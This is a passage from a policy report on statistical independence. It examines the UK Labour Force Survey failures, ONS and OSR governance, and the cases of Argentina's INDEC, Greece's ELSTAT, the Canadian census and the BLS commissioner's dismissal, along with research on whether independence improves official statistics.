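OSR gave its first warning three and a half years before the figures failed, and long before most users noticed anything. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the regulator protects its sister organisation. But the LFS kept its accreditation until after ONS had withdrawn the figures, so OSR sent the public its clearest signal too late to be useful. Humpherson's account suggests an innocent explanation, that the new weights did give sound results for a while. But OSR still had doubts about them in July 2023, and suspending accreditation then would have given the Bank and others three months' notice.

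The hearing reflects worse on the Board. Sam Carling, a Labour member of the committee, pointed out that OSR's 2020 assessment was public, yet he could find no concern about response rates in the Board's minutes before September 2023. Chote replied that the Board had known about the long decline, which affects surveys in many countries, but that nobody had told it about the recent fall or the decision on the boost. Ian Diamond, the National Statistician at the time, had told another committee that he learned of the problem only in September or October 2023. When MPs asked whether he should have known earlier, he referred them to the director of economic statistics.

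The Labour Force Survey (LFS) has partly recovered. ONS has hired more interviewers, and by July 2025 response to the first of the five interviews had almost returned to its pre-pandemic level, though response to the later ones lagged. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Darren Tierney, Permanent secretary, Office for National Statistics* (2026) summarises a February progress report that also points to larger samples. But when the Board discussed statistics without accreditation in March, the largest group still had some connection with the LFS (UK Statistics Authority, 2026).

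Doubts also remain about the headline figures. Curtis (2026), in *We don't know how many people are unemployed*, noted that in the latest figures unemployment had fallen to 4.6% while more people were claiming unemployment-related benefits. Tax records showed 32,000 fewer employees over the same three months. Curtis accepts that these sources measure different things and need not agree. He adds that in other months the difference has gone the other way, and ministers have taken the blame for a rise in unemployment that may not have happened.

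### Where the money and the warnings went

UKSA and the Cabinet Office commissioned Robert Devereux, a former head of large government departments who had started his career as a statistician, to find out what had gone wrong at ONS. He and others spoke to about 200 staff. In his review, published in June 2025, he attributed the problems to choices that managers made, or avoided making, over several years.

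Chote told the July hearing how this had happened. ONS did well in the pandemic, when it ran a large infection survey and then a census. It won money for ambitious new programmes in the 2021 spending review, and also agreed to many users' requests for new statistics. The government had ring-fenced the programme money, so ONS could not move it to the surveys that needed it. Economic statistics relied on old computer systems and teams too small to check the data they received. One of the new programmes, the Integrated Data Service, was supposed to link records from across government for research. The government cancelled it in 2024 because it had not delivered the expected benefits.

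So ONS's most important work was short of money, partly through its own doing. Its recovery plan puts £10 million and 150 people into the core teams. This is a small commitment for an organisation with more than 5,000 staff, which suggests that ONS could have afforded to protect the survey if its leaders had thought it urgent.

Devereux found that bad news did not reach senior managers and the Board as it should have. Chote agreed that from about 2023 some papers to the Board were too optimistic. Emma Rourke, the acting National Statistician, described attempts to get managers two or three levels down to speak up, but conceded that ONS had seldom checked months later whether those attempts had worked.

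OSR reached a similar diagnosis from outside. In April 2025, the first findings of its review of economic statistics said that worsening data and unclear priorities had together left core work short of resources. OSR told ONS to publish a recovery plan for its surveys, which ONS did within about two months. It also told ONS to check its data sources one by one and publish the results, but at the start of July OSR was still waiting for that work to begin. The demand for a plan still got a much quicker result than the 2020 warning had, though it was not the only pressure on ONS. By then the figures had publicly failed, two parliamentary committees were asking questions and Diamond had resigned.

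### One job becomes two

Devereux recommended splitting the National Statistician's job, at least for a time, so that one person would lead the statistical profession and another would run ONS. Chote and Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, accepted this in the *UK Statistics Authority and Cabinet Office response to the Devereux Review*. They also agreed to look at the governance of ONS, "in the expectation that we will change the primary legislation".

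The new arrangement doesn't match the law. Under the 2007 Act, the National Statistician remains chief executive and head of ONS, but a Permanent Secretary runs it day to day under delegated powers, according to a December 2025 letter to PACAC that Beyond the Vote (2025) summarises. Darren Tierney is the Permanent Secretary and André Loranger is the National Statistician.

This separates management from statistics inside the producer, but not the producer from its regulator. It makes some sense as a response to the LFS's problems, because Diamond's job was probably too large for one person. An untested risk is that a chief statistician may have the last word on methods but depend on a colleague for the interviewers, computers and staff to carry them out. Operational decisions can ruin statistics, as the withdrawal of the boost did.

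### Firmer control or more independence?

PACAC's present chair, Simon Hoare, drew a different lesson from the affair. At the 3 November hearing in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), he called UKSA's independence a "trump card". He thought nobody in the Cabinet Office or Number 10 had felt able to question the organisation and expect a full and truthful answer. Earlier in the inquiry, he had suggested that it might have helped if the National Statistician had answered to one person, either a minister or the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service.

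The Royal Statistical Society, the Royal Economic Society, the charity Sense about Science and the National Institute of Economic and Social Research had already objected to that idea in a letter to Hoare, *Independence of the UK's statistical system* (Aston, Brown, Rasul and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that he was right to ask why ONS had reacted so slowly, but doubted that independence was the cause. They pointed to Humpherson's view that ONS had been defensive and slow to respond to outside criticism. They wanted the Board and Parliament to hold ONS more firmly to account, with a larger role for PACAC, but were "very wary" of making its leaders accountable to a minister.

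Josh Simons, then the minister responsible, argued at a hearing in November that ONS staff are civil servants and therefore accountable to ministers, but that the Cabinet Office would never interfere in the production of statistics. Little told the same hearing that she line-managed both the Permanent Secretary and the National Statistician. She now meets the Permanent Secretary almost every week.

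The facts better support the learned societies' account of the cause. The Minister for the Cabinet Office already appointed most of the Board and could give it directions if it failed seriously. Little herself said that the problems had been "in plain sight for several years". Ministers and officials had the power to ask about a response rate that OSR had published. The societies' remedy is less convincing because it relies on the Board and Parliament, and neither had stopped the decline.

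Hoare's concern and theirs are compatible up to a point. A minister who asks ONS why fewer people are answering its survey, and what it will do about it, is asking about performance, whereas one who asks it to try different weights because unemployment looks too high is interfering with a method. But both conversations can take place in the same weekly meeting, where no outsider can hear them. The Cabinet Office and UKSA could easily reduce suspicion of interference by publishing what they discuss.

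### PACAC's report of 2026

The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee (PACAC) reported on 11 September 2026, after Chote and Diamond had both left. It blamed a toxic culture at the top of ONS around the time that the LFS and other statistics became unreliable, and criticised both the UKSA Board and the Cabinet Office for failing to take appropriate action (*ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures*, 2026). It also praised the efforts to put things right.

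In 2019, PACAC worried that UKSA could not regulate ONS properly because UKSA also ran it. In its summary of the new report, by contrast, PACAC does not mention OSR or a split, and blames the people who managed and supervised the producer. The issue had come up during the inquiry, however, in November 2025, when Carling called it "bizarre" that one board oversaw both ONS and its regulator and asked whether this was contributing to the governance problems. Little answered that changes to the Board were under active consideration and that she wanted to wait for the committee's report and a new chair.

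UKSA and the government replied to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee on 20 November 2026. UKSA accepted the committee's findings and agreed that culture had been a significant factor, and the Cabinet Office largely agreed, according to the committee's *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full* (2026). They promised to revisit ONS's leadership structure "over the coming months" and to keep the committee informed about the Transformed Labour Force Survey.

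PACAC's account of these replies contains no commitment to a new law. That looks like a retreat from June 2025, when Chote and Little expected to change the Act as a priority. By February 2026 the Board was less keen. The UK Statistics Authority's *Letter from UKSA Interim Chair to PACAC Chair* (2026) said that, with the recovery under way, the Board would put off decisions on its structure until it had the committee's report and a permanent chair. It now has the report, but UKSA was still advertising for the chair in the autumn. Even the change promised in 2025 was about governing ONS better. Lievesley separately asked for OSR's reporting line to be put into the Act, and there is no date for that either.

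The Royal Statistical Society (2026) told Loranger in November that it welcomed PACAC's analysis and would make its own recommendations on governance and accountability to Parliament. It also encouraged him to concentrate on economic statistics first. As a chief statistician who had just inherited the LFS, he would probably have reached the same view himself.

### What would a split change?

A separate regulator could not have made people agree to be interviewed. It also would not have stopped ONS from spending its money on new programmes or withdrawing the boost. OSR's difficulty with the LFS was that ONS was slow to act on what OSR published, and moving OSR to another legal body would not have given it the power to make ONS act. The Statistics Commission, the separate watchdog that came before UKSA, could only investigate and advise.

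The shared Board may even make OSR tougher. Chote told MPs that the Regulation Committee, if anything, pushed OSR to be more critical. Humpherson agreed, but he reported to Chote and was sitting beside him, so his agreement is weak evidence on its own. However, the Interim Chair's letter of February 2026 refers to a review of the Board's effectiveness that credited the committee's non-executive members with making OSR's recommendations clearer and more direct, and an outside regulator would lose their support.

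One of the better arguments for a split, as Chote himself pointed out, is that ONS has no board of its own. The Board that oversees it must also look after OSR and hundreds of other producers. A board responsible only for ONS would have had more time to ask why response was falling, and might have heard about the boost. But it would still have depended on managers to tell it the truth, and the present Board got into difficulty by relying on them. Parliament could also create such a board inside UKSA without moving OSR.

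The other argument is that OSR is poorly placed to criticise the Board, because OSR's head reports to the Board's chair and the Board approves OSR's budget. OSR judges whether producers are well run as well as whether their figures are sound, and by 2023 the Board's weak supervision was part of the problem at ONS. PACAC eventually told the Board that it had failed, which OSR could hardly have done, however freely it criticised ONS. OSR was in the same position over the RPI, where the problem from 2013 to 2019 was the Board's own inaction. Internal barriers between ONS and OSR cannot fix this, because the Board oversees both.

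Appearances also matter. At the July hearing Luke Taylor, an MP on the committee that examines UKSA, spoke to Humpherson as if OSR had been trying to rescue the survey. "It is not us; it is ONS," Humpherson replied. If an MP questioning the witness can confuse the two bodies, most users of statistics probably do too.

On the evidence of these two cases, a full split would not have prevented either failure, though it might have brought the RPI request forward by a few years and led to an earlier public judgement on the Board. It would also require a regulator with around 50 staff to set up its own finance, legal and personnel functions, and put ONS's managers through another reorganisation while the office is still recovering. Giving ONS its own board and writing OSR's separate status into the Act would solve most of the problems with less expense and disruption.

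If Parliament does go further, it will have to decide who appoints and funds the new regulator. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, gets its budget through a commission of MPs rather than from a minister. OSR would need something similar, because a split that left it dependent on the Cabinet Office would move it closer to the ministers whose use of statistics it also has to criticise.

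## What happened when governments clashed with their statisticians?

In the four cases here, governments or courts came into conflict with statisticians, whereas the Retail Prices Index and the Labour Force Survey went wrong without a minister asking for a more favourable figure. Argentina's government took control of the inflation figure, and Greek courts convicted a chief statistician over how he had released the deficit figure. Canada's government changed the census against professional advice, and the US president dismissed the head of a statistical agency after a weak employment report.

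### Argentina

A military government created Argentina's statistical office, INDEC, by law in 1968. The law, whose text appears in Estadística Ciudad's *Marco legal de las estadísticas oficiales* (2015), put INDEC under a government secretariat, let the executive appoint its director, and required the office to keep individual answers secret. It did little to protect INDEC from ministers, but the office built a good professional reputation under it.

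Inflation in Argentina rose above 12% in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to contain it. A chart in Alberto Cavallo's *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (2021) shows that the government first tried to identify the shops where INDEC collected prices. Officials who knew the sample could have lowered the index by putting pressure on those shops alone, without altering any figures.

In January 2007 the Argentine government took direct control of INDEC, dismissed the people responsible for the consumer price index and moved other technicians to different posts. Graciela Bevacqua, who had run the index, says she lost her job for refusing orders to manipulate data, according to GlobalCapital's *Wrong number*. Guillermo Moreno, the commerce secretary, was central to the takeover. He was also responsible for the price controls, so a policy user now had power over the figure that showed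 whether his policy was working.

#### Official and online inflation

Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, estimated how far the official figures were too low. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software recorded every price each day on the website of a large supermarket in each of five countries (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela). He divided each product's price by its price the day before and took the geometric mean of these ratios within each category of goods. He then linked the daily results into an index for each category and, except in Venezuela, combined these indexes using official weights.

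The method did well when tested on the other four countries. Average annual inflation in Chile was 3.00% in the online index and 3.19% in the matching official one. In Venezuela it was 27.43% online and 29.38% officially. In Argentina, however, it was 20.14% online but only 8.38% officially. Over the whole period, Argentina's online index more than doubled, while the official one rose by 35%.

Cavallo looked for innocent explanations. Inflation was also much higher than the official figure at a second supermarket, which sold only online and to richer customers, and among goods under price controls. He then rebuilt the official basket of basic foods from the 45 products and weights INDEC had published, and found that its cost had risen by 91%, not the official 31%. Farmers' roadblocks in March 2008 sharply raised the basket's online cost, but its official cost hardly moved.

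However, official inflation rose and fell at the same times as inflation in the online index. Cavallo could closely reproduce the official index by taking a third of the online inflation he observed each day. He suspects that officials left the individual prices alone and changed the totals, which only a handful of people see at the end of the calculation. If so, an inspector who accompanied the price collectors would not have detected the manipulation.

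The study covers food, drink and household products, which made up just under half of the Argentine index, so the 20% figure is not an estimate of overall inflation. But it is hard to think of an honest method that would produce a gap this large for more than three years. The government also raised the minimum wage by about 25% in both 2011 and 2012, which fits Cavallo's figures better than the official ones.

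A false price index distorts every statistic that depends on it. Cavallo used online prices to estimate that 25.9% of people in Argentina were poor, compared with 9.9% in the official figures. He put economic growth in the year to March 2011 at roughly 0.5%, while the government reported 10%. INDEC, the national statistics agency, later stopped publishing poverty figures.

Some economists thought the government wanted to pay less interest on inflation-linked bonds, or to keep tax revenue it would otherwise have shared with the provinces. Cavallo considers both gains small compared with the damage. He thinks the government probably meant to hide a rise in inflation that it expected to be brief, and then found it harder and harder to admit the lie.

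#### Fines, censure and rebuilding

By the end of 2007, surveys found that people expected inflation of 30%, and provincial governments and private economists were publishing estimates well above INDEC's. In February 2011 the government sent economists letters that imposed large fines and threatened them with prison if they kept publishing. GlobalCapital reported that the letters relied on a fair-trading law and accused the forecasters of misleading consumers with false information. Most of the economists stopped, and seven provinces announced that they would too. Opposition members of Congress got around the threats by publishing an average of the private estimates. Cavallo's data were harder to suppress because he could collect them from abroad.

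The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires its members to supply accurate data. It found Argentina in breach of this duty in July 2011, four and a half years after the takeover. On 1 February 2013, the IMF (2013) censured Argentina and told the government to correct its inflation and GDP figures by 29 September. But Argentina had paid off its IMF loans in 2006 and had little to lose by ignoring the deadline.

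The real repairs began after voters elected a new government in late 2015. A crisis of confidence led the government to declare a "National Statistical Emergency" in 2016 (Daniel and Lanata Briones, *Battles over numbers*, 2019). INDEC stopped publishing the price index for several months while it built a new one. By August it had also revised its GDP series, and the IMF praised the government's "extraordinary efforts" (IMF, 2016). The IMF lifted the censure on 9 November (IMF, 2016).

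The new government was much quicker to repair the figures than to reform the law. In 2019 it sent Congress a bill to give INDEC professional independence, but Congress did not pass it. In the bill's text, published by the lower house (Cámara de Diputados, 2019), the government argued for separating those who make policy from those who measure its results. It claimed that INDEC had enjoyed "total and absolute" independence for four years and that the bill would make this permanent. Another bill in the lower house proposed a board whose members would serve for eight years, with some named by the opposition. In 2025 INDEC's director, Marco Lavagna, signed a resolution that consolidated the office's rules in line with the UN principles, as El Cronista's *Cambia el INDEC para siempre* reported. But the executive could still appoint and replace the director.

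#### Why Marco Lavagna left in 2026

Lavagna resigned on 2 February 2026, eight days before INDEC was due to publish the first results of an updated price index. The update would have replaced the index's 2004 spending patterns with those from a 2017–18 household survey, giving more weight to services such as rent and utilities and less to food. The American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) said that the method had been ready for over a year and that INDEC had announced the date months ahead.

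Lavagna said only that it was time for "new projects and challenges" (Otaola, 2026, *Tension over inflationary data casts shadow over Argentine financial market*). The economy minister, Luis Caputo, said Lavagna had wanted to introduce the index at once, while Caputo and President Javier Milei wanted to wait until inflation had come down for good (Buenos Aires Times, 2026, *Argentina shelves inflation revamp after statistics chief quits*). Lavagna has not confirmed this, but Caputo had little reason to invent a story that made the government look worse.

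Caputo argued that changing the method while inflation was falling might have made people suspect manipulation. That worry would be reasonable if the new index had been likely to show lower inflation, but by some estimates it would have shown higher inflation. MercoPress (2026) noted that a higher reading would have made it harder to meet the 10.1% inflation target in the 2026 budget. Caputo expected the difference to be very small, which makes the delay harder to justify.

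He denied interfering and called the departure "friendly" in the Buenos Aires Times' *Government denies interference after INDEC chief’s departure* (2026). Yet by his own account, ministers decided when the statisticians could start using a new method, a decision the European code would leave to Lavagna. Julia Strada, an opposition congresswoman, called it "a trick" in Reuters' *In Argentina, inflation data dispute kindles fears of political meddling* (2026). In the Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina’s INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index*, an INDEC staff member said it felt like 2007 again.

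The comparison with 2007 is exaggerated. The government delayed a better index, but nobody has produced evidence that it falsified the existing one. Lavagna's successor, Pedro Lines, was already INDEC's technical director. The published figures have also been unfavourable to the government. Prices rose by 33.1% in the year to October 2026, according to Página|12's *La inflación de octubre fue del 2,2% según el INDEC* (2026), more than three times the budget target.

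Nearly twenty years after the takeover, the courts have still not settled the earlier scandal. In *Alegato Causa N° 5197/2007 Manipulación de datos en el INDEC*, the prosecutors Luciani and Ipohorski Lenkiewicz (2024) accused Moreno of abusing his authority and revealing secret data. A court gave him a three-year suspended sentence and banned him from public office for six years, and an appeal court upheld both penalties in 2025, according to La Voz's *La Justicia confirmó la condena contra Guillermo Moreno por manipular datos*. But the main conviction could still be overturned, because the appeal court has since ordered a new ruling on whether the case came too late, as Petrillo reported in July 2026 in *Casación ordenó evaluar la prescripción de la causa contra Guillermo Moreno*. In September, Cappiello (2026) reported in *Mandan a un tribunal oral a revisar si corresponde anular la condena*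 that judges had rejected the prosecutor's challenge to that order.

### Greece

Greece strengthened the legal protection of its statisticians just before the clash. In March 2010, during the debt crisis, parliament replaced the finance ministry's statistical service with ELSTAT, an independent authority with its own board. Andreas Georgiou, an IMF statistician, became its president in August. The European code gave him "sole responsibility" for the figures, but this was not yet binding EU law.

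The estimate of the 2009 deficit had changed several times before Georgiou arrived:

| When the figure came out | Government deficit for 2009, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| Spring 2009 (forecast) | 3.7 |
| October 2009, after a change of government (forecast) | 12.5 |
| April 2010 | 13.6 |
| November 2010, under Georgiou | 15.4 |

Part of the last increase came from counting several loss-making public enterprises as part of the government, as EU rules required. Eurostat had published Greece's earlier figures with reservations, which it withdrew in November 2010. European officials therefore acted as a regulator for this statistic. They had the expertise and access to check it, and a strong reason to do so because other euro countries were lending Greece money.

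Some Greeks accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify harsher austerity. This is implausible as an explanation of the crisis because his revision added 1.8 percentage points to a deficit that had already grown by 9.9 points, and Greece had agreed its first rescue loan three months before he took office.

#### Who decides the figures?

Prosecutors spent years pursuing Georgiou and two senior colleagues over the alleged inflation of the deficit, but the conviction that stood concerned procedure. Members of ELSTAT's board had demanded a vote on the revised figures for 2006 to 2009, and Georgiou sent the figures to Eurostat without one. The first court acquitted him unanimously. In 2017 an appeal court convicted him of breach of duty and gave him a two-year suspended sentence, the maximum, according to Xafa's *A black spot in the Greek judiciary*.

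The courts in effect interpreted "sole responsibility" as allowing a board to approve the figures. Board members who vote on the size of a deficit can bargain over it, and some may owe their seats to politicians. A chief statistician who decides alone can make mistakes or choose a convenient method, but a board can question the methods and publish its disagreement without having a veto. Eurostat was also better placed than ELSTAT's board to find an error, and it accepted the figures.

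Georgiou asked the Greek courts to let the EU's Court of Justice settle what the code meant, but they refused. On 14 March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, ruled unanimously that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial because its highest court had not given reasons for turning down his request. Georgiou welcomed the judgment in IOL's *Greek statistician Andreas Georgiou the Galileo Galilei of statistics is vindicated* and said the human rights court had also called for a retrial.

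The court found Georgiou's trial unfair and left the next step to Greece. It did not rule on who should decide a statistic. Supporters have sometimes overstated this judgment. Xafa wrote in 2024, in *The judicial ordeal of ELSTAT's Andreas Georgiou continues*, that the court had "acquitted" him, which it has no power to do. In a separate case, Georgiou was waiting for a decision on his appeal against a finding of "simple slander" when Amstat News published *March Brings Welcome News for Andreas Georgiou* in 2023.

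The Greek courts' reading of the code seems to stand despite all this. In *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*, Xafa (2025) still criticised the judges for ignoring evidence in Georgiou's favour. In March 2026 O'Hanlon spoke of the case as concluded.

O'Hanlon regards the prosecution as a political campaign disguised as a legal one. He thinks the European authorities' silence was worse because they knew the most serious charges had no foundation. Their reason for staying silent was a policy against interfering in court proceedings or commenting on the findings. Even under that policy, Eurostat could have stated in general terms, without mentioning Georgiou, that the code does not require a vote. A chief statistician in another country could then have relied on that statement.

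### Canada

Canadian statisticians had relied mostly on custom for control over their methods. Before 2017 the chief statistician served at the government's pleasure, and the law gave a minister responsibility for Statistics Canada without stating who decided its methods. Ministers normally left methods to the statisticians, but the cabinet had the legal power to set the census questions.

In June 2010 the Canadian government replaced the compulsory long census questionnaire with a voluntary survey of about a third of households. A fifth of households had received the long questionnaire in the previous census, and it covered subjects such as income, work and housing. Tony Clement, the minister responsible, gave the impression that Statistics Canada was content with the change. Munir Sheikh, the chief statistician, could not contradict him in public while in the post, because Canadian officials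 give their advice in confidence. Sheikh resigned on 21 July and said in his statement that a voluntary survey "can not" replace a compulsory census.

This is why outsiders learned of the disagreement so quickly. The government went ahead anyway, and the results supported Sheikh's position. The response rate fell from about 94% in 2006 to 69% in 2011. Because the new survey went to more households, it still collected answers from a larger share of the population, roughly 23% compared with 19%. But the extra households could not remove the bias from refusals, and Statistics Canada withheld results for about a quarter of municipalities, mostly small ones, because it considered the data too unreliable.

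A new government restored the compulsory form in November 2015, and 98% of the households that received it in 2016 responded. But nobody can go back and collect the missing 2011 data, so anyone tracking a town's poverty rate from 2006 to 2016 has a doubtful figure for 2011, or none.

#### Making ministers give their orders in public

Parliament amended the Statistics Act in December 2017. The chief statistician now has a renewable term of up to five years, and the government can dismiss the holder only for cause. The Act makes the chief statistician responsible for methods and for the content and timing of releases, but lets the government override those decisions in public:

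- The cabinet can give directions on methods and operations only through a formal order, which the minister must put before Parliament.
- The minister can give directions on which statistics to collect. The chief statistician can insist on having such a direction in writing, and on its publication, before acting on it.

These rules deal with the problem Sheikh faced. A minister can no longer easily blame the statisticians for a decision they opposed, and a chief statistician can tell the public whose decision it was without resigning. But the second rule works only if the chief statistician is willing to use it, and requesting publication means openly challenging the minister who may later recommend whether to reappoint them.

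The Act also does not guarantee a compulsory long form. A government could repeat the 2010 decision, provided it did so openly. That compromise is defensible for compulsion, which is partly a political question, but it would be a poor one for the inflation rate, because an order to use a particular formula would still produce a bad figure even if the government published the order.

A statistics producer that cannot run its own computer systems can also lose control of when and how it publishes. Sheikh's successor, Wayne Smith, resigned in September 2016 because Statistics Canada had to use a central government agency for its computing. Nobody had asked him to change a number, but he believed the arrangement gave the agency an effective veto over the office's work.

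### United States

Most US statistical agencies belong to the departments whose policies their figures describe, so federal rules are meant to keep their operations separate. The Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the president's office, sets many of these rules. Its directives require agencies to produce impartial statistics and to publish the main economic indicators on a fixed schedule. The Council of Economic Advisers gives the president those indicators shortly before the public receives them. Congress put the agencies' basic duties into law in 2018. A 2024 regulation required departments to support their statistical agencies in these duties and to leave decisions about methods and releases to them.

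The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has much weaker protection. Commissioners serve a four-year term "unless sooner removed", and the law does not require the president to give a good reason for removing them early. Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer on 1 August 2025, about a year and a half into her term.

That morning BLS had reported that employers added 73,000 jobs in July. It had also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump claimed the figures were rigged to make him and his party look bad, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. Other officials argued that the size of the revisions showed that BLS needed new leadership.

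Large revisions are a legitimate complaint, but they have an ordinary explanation. BLS publishes its first estimate before all the employers in its survey have replied, and revises it twice as more answers arrive. If it waited, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would have to set interest rates with older information. The commissioner does not see the monthly figures until the staff have finished them, so McEntarfer had little opportunity to rig them. William Beach, who had run BLS during Trump's first term, called the dismissal groundless and a dangerous precedent.

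#### Who has run BLS since, and did the figures change?

William Wiatrowski, the long-serving deputy, ran BLS for the next year. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the agency, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans opposed it. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto on 7 August 2026. Erica Groshen, who headed BLS from 2013 to 2017, told Mutikani that Matsumoto worried her much less than Antoni because he knew the agency and had not published political work. The Senate's power to reject nominees thus gave BLS some protection after Trump dismissed the commissioner.

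There is no evidence that BLS began to skew its statistics in the president's favor. It reported job losses in several months of 2025 and 2026, and a jump in inflation connected with the war with Iran. On the morning of Matsumoto's confirmation, it published the largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal.

Secret manipulation would also be difficult to keep up. Once a year BLS adjusts its job counts to match records from the states' unemployment insurance systems, which cover nearly every employee. Someone who added false jobs would have to falsify those records too, or the jobs would disappear at the next adjustment. Private companies publish their own employment estimates, and the government has not threatened to fine them.

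The quality of the figures suffered for other reasons. By one estimate, more than a third of the senior posts at BLS were vacant at the start of 2026, after the staff losses of 2025. BLS reduced the sample for the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown then prevented it from collecting some of the data for October 2025. BLS published no unemployment rate for that month, the first such gap in its history, and could not publish monthly inflation rates for October and November. The administration had also disbanded the outside committees that advised BLS on its methods. None of this pushed the figures in a particular direction, but smaller samples and missing data make honest errors more likely, and the next large revision will give a president another excuse to call the figures rigged.

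BLS held public meetings in May 2026 on how to deal with the missing data. Matsumoto has promised that career staff will approve any change of method, and that BLS will announce it beforehand and publish the research behind it. He would also be the only political appointee in the agency. These commitments are sensible, but he can be dismissed as easily as McEntarfer was.

His staff may become less secure too. The administration is removing job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees whose work it considers related to policy. Groshen fears this will include statisticians because their figures influence policy, even though they don't make it. Losing those protections would matter more than losing one commissioner, because staff with secure jobs kept the figures honest after August 2025. Argentina's government, by contrast, began by removing the people who did the calculations.

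### Which protections held?

| | What held | What failed | Who could check from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 2007–15 | Prices on shops' websites, which the government could not control | The statistical law and the staff's jobs | The IMF, slowly |
| Greece, from 2010 | European checks on the deficit | The head's "sole responsibility", in Greek courts | Eurostat, for the figures only |
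| Canada, 2010 | The chief statistician's freedom to resign and explain why | The custom of leaving methods to statisticians | An advisory council with no power to decide |
| United States, from 2025 | Career staff, routine revisions and the Senate | The commissioner's four-year term | OMB, which works for the president |

Formal independence did not predict which figures would stay sound. ELSTAT's legal separation from ministers protected its head, Georgiou, from their orders but not from his own board or the courts, which convicted him. BLS is part of a cabinet department, yet its figures survived the dismissal of its head. Operational separation protected them, because several hundred people would have had to cooperate in a fraud or at least keep quiet about it. A large staff may not be enough, though. If Cavallo is right, a few people at the end of the process changed Argentina's totals.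 Outsiders need enough published detail to add the figures up themselves.

None of the four countries had a national statistics regulator like the UK's OSR. A regulator would probably have made the least difference in Argentina, where a government that replaced INDEC's staff and fined private economists could also have quickly replaced the regulator's board. The IMF was outside the government's control, but it took years to act and had no leverage because Argentina did not need a loan. Eurostat had far more influence in Greece because the country depended on European lenders.

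In Canada, a regulator could have warned in public that the voluntary survey would be worse, and Sheikh might then have kept his job. The cabinet could still have ignored the warning, as it ignored him. In the United States, a respected regulator could have explained within hours that the revisions were routine and that it had found no sign of rigging. This would not have stopped Trump from dismissing McEntarfer, but it might have made the accusation less believable and helped limit the loss of trust.

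In Greece, a regulator might have changed the outcome. Board members who distrusted the deficit figure could have complained to its experts, who could have examined the method and published their findings. The regulator could also have told the judges how statisticians understood the code. Without a regulator, a dispute about who approves a statistic went to a criminal court.

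## Does independence make statistics better or more trusted?

The disputes in Argentina, Greece, Canada and the United States are well known because something went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how much independence helps in ordinary times. Researchers have tried to measure this by comparing many countries, tracking market prices before and after a rule change, and surveying the public.

Studies of statistical independence examine whether published figures are accurate, whether some people can use them before everyone else, and whether people believe them. These are separate questions, and the answers can differ for the same figure. ONS could calculate inflation correctly, but an official could still leak the figure to a trader the night before publication, and half the country could think ministers had made it up.

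The evidence is strongest on leaks. After ONS stopped giving ministers early access to its figures in 2017, the signs of informed trading that had preceded its releases almost disappeared. There is also good evidence that autocracies exaggerate economic growth, but much less on whether an independent statistical office produces more accurate figures. Most of the evidence on trust comes from opinion polls, which can't show why people believe a figure.

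### Economic growth and night-time light

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, checked official growth figures against satellite measurements of night-time light, which a government can't change as easily as the GDP figures it publishes. The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. It uses GDP data from the World Bank and political freedom scores from Freedom House, a US organisation.

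Martinez asked whether reported GDP rose more for the same increase in light in less free countries. If 10% more light goes with 3% more reported GDP in a democracy but 4% in an autocracy, either the autocracy produces more for the same increase in light or it overstates its growth by a third. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. If nobody corrected the figures, reported GDP would be about 15% too high after twenty years.

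In an earlier draft, Martinez (2017) reported that economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and statistical capacity did not explain the gap between autocracies and other countries. The gap was also wider in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country had become ineligible for foreign aid and so no longer gained from looking poor. Differences in street lighting are unlikely to explain that pattern.

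The 35% estimate is based on the assumption that democracies report growth honestly. If they exaggerate too, autocracies exaggerate by more than 35%. Chan and colleagues used the same kind of satellite data to look for exaggeration by democracies. They found that when democracies over-reported growth by about 1%, support for the incumbent then rose by about 0.5%. But this could happen without manipulation, because some real growth, in banking or software for instance, produces little extra light. The method would count that growth as over-reporting, and voters may reward the government for it.

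### Why a political system is a poor stand-in

Autocracies tend to have weaker courts, legislatures and newspapers as well as weaker statistical offices, and any of these could explain the exaggeration Martinez found. A score for political freedom can't separate their effects, so the result doesn't prove that independent statisticians produce better figures.

Statistical offices also vary widely among countries with similar political systems. Argentina was holding competitive elections when its government took over INDEC, and the takeover would hardly have changed the country's democracy score.

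The law is not a reliable guide to how independent an office is in practice either. INSEE, France's national statistical office, is a directorate of the economy ministry, and in January 2007 it had no legal guarantee of independence. The European statisticians who reviewed it that month still concluded that it worked "without political interference", though they strongly recommended putting its independence into law. A researcher who scored only the French statute would have rated INSEE poorly. Prévost tried to avoid this problem by measuring informal as well as formal independence.

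### Studies that measure independence directly

The Ibrahim Index of African Governance scores statistical offices on whether they can choose what data to collect, whether they can publish without government clearance, and whether they have enough money to do both. According to the World Bank, a quarter of African countries meet none of these conditions and only five meet more than half. The bank found that offices with higher scores also did better on its own index of statistical performance.

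But the correlation partly reflects how independence is scored, because adequate funding raises an office's score and also helps it publish more and better data. Richer or better-run countries may also do well on both measures. The World Bank itself says cause and effect are hard to study here. An index of statistical performance is also a poor test for manipulation, because a government could publish hundreds of sound tables on time and still understate inflation by a percentage point.

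Briviba and colleagues compared official GDP worldwide with GDP predicted from night-time light for the years 2013 to 2019, and treated the gap between the two as possible manipulation. After allowing for democracy, press freedom, the mix of industries and other differences, they found that independence made no difference to the gap. This finding applies only to Africa, because they measured independence with the Ibrahim scores, which don't cover other regions.

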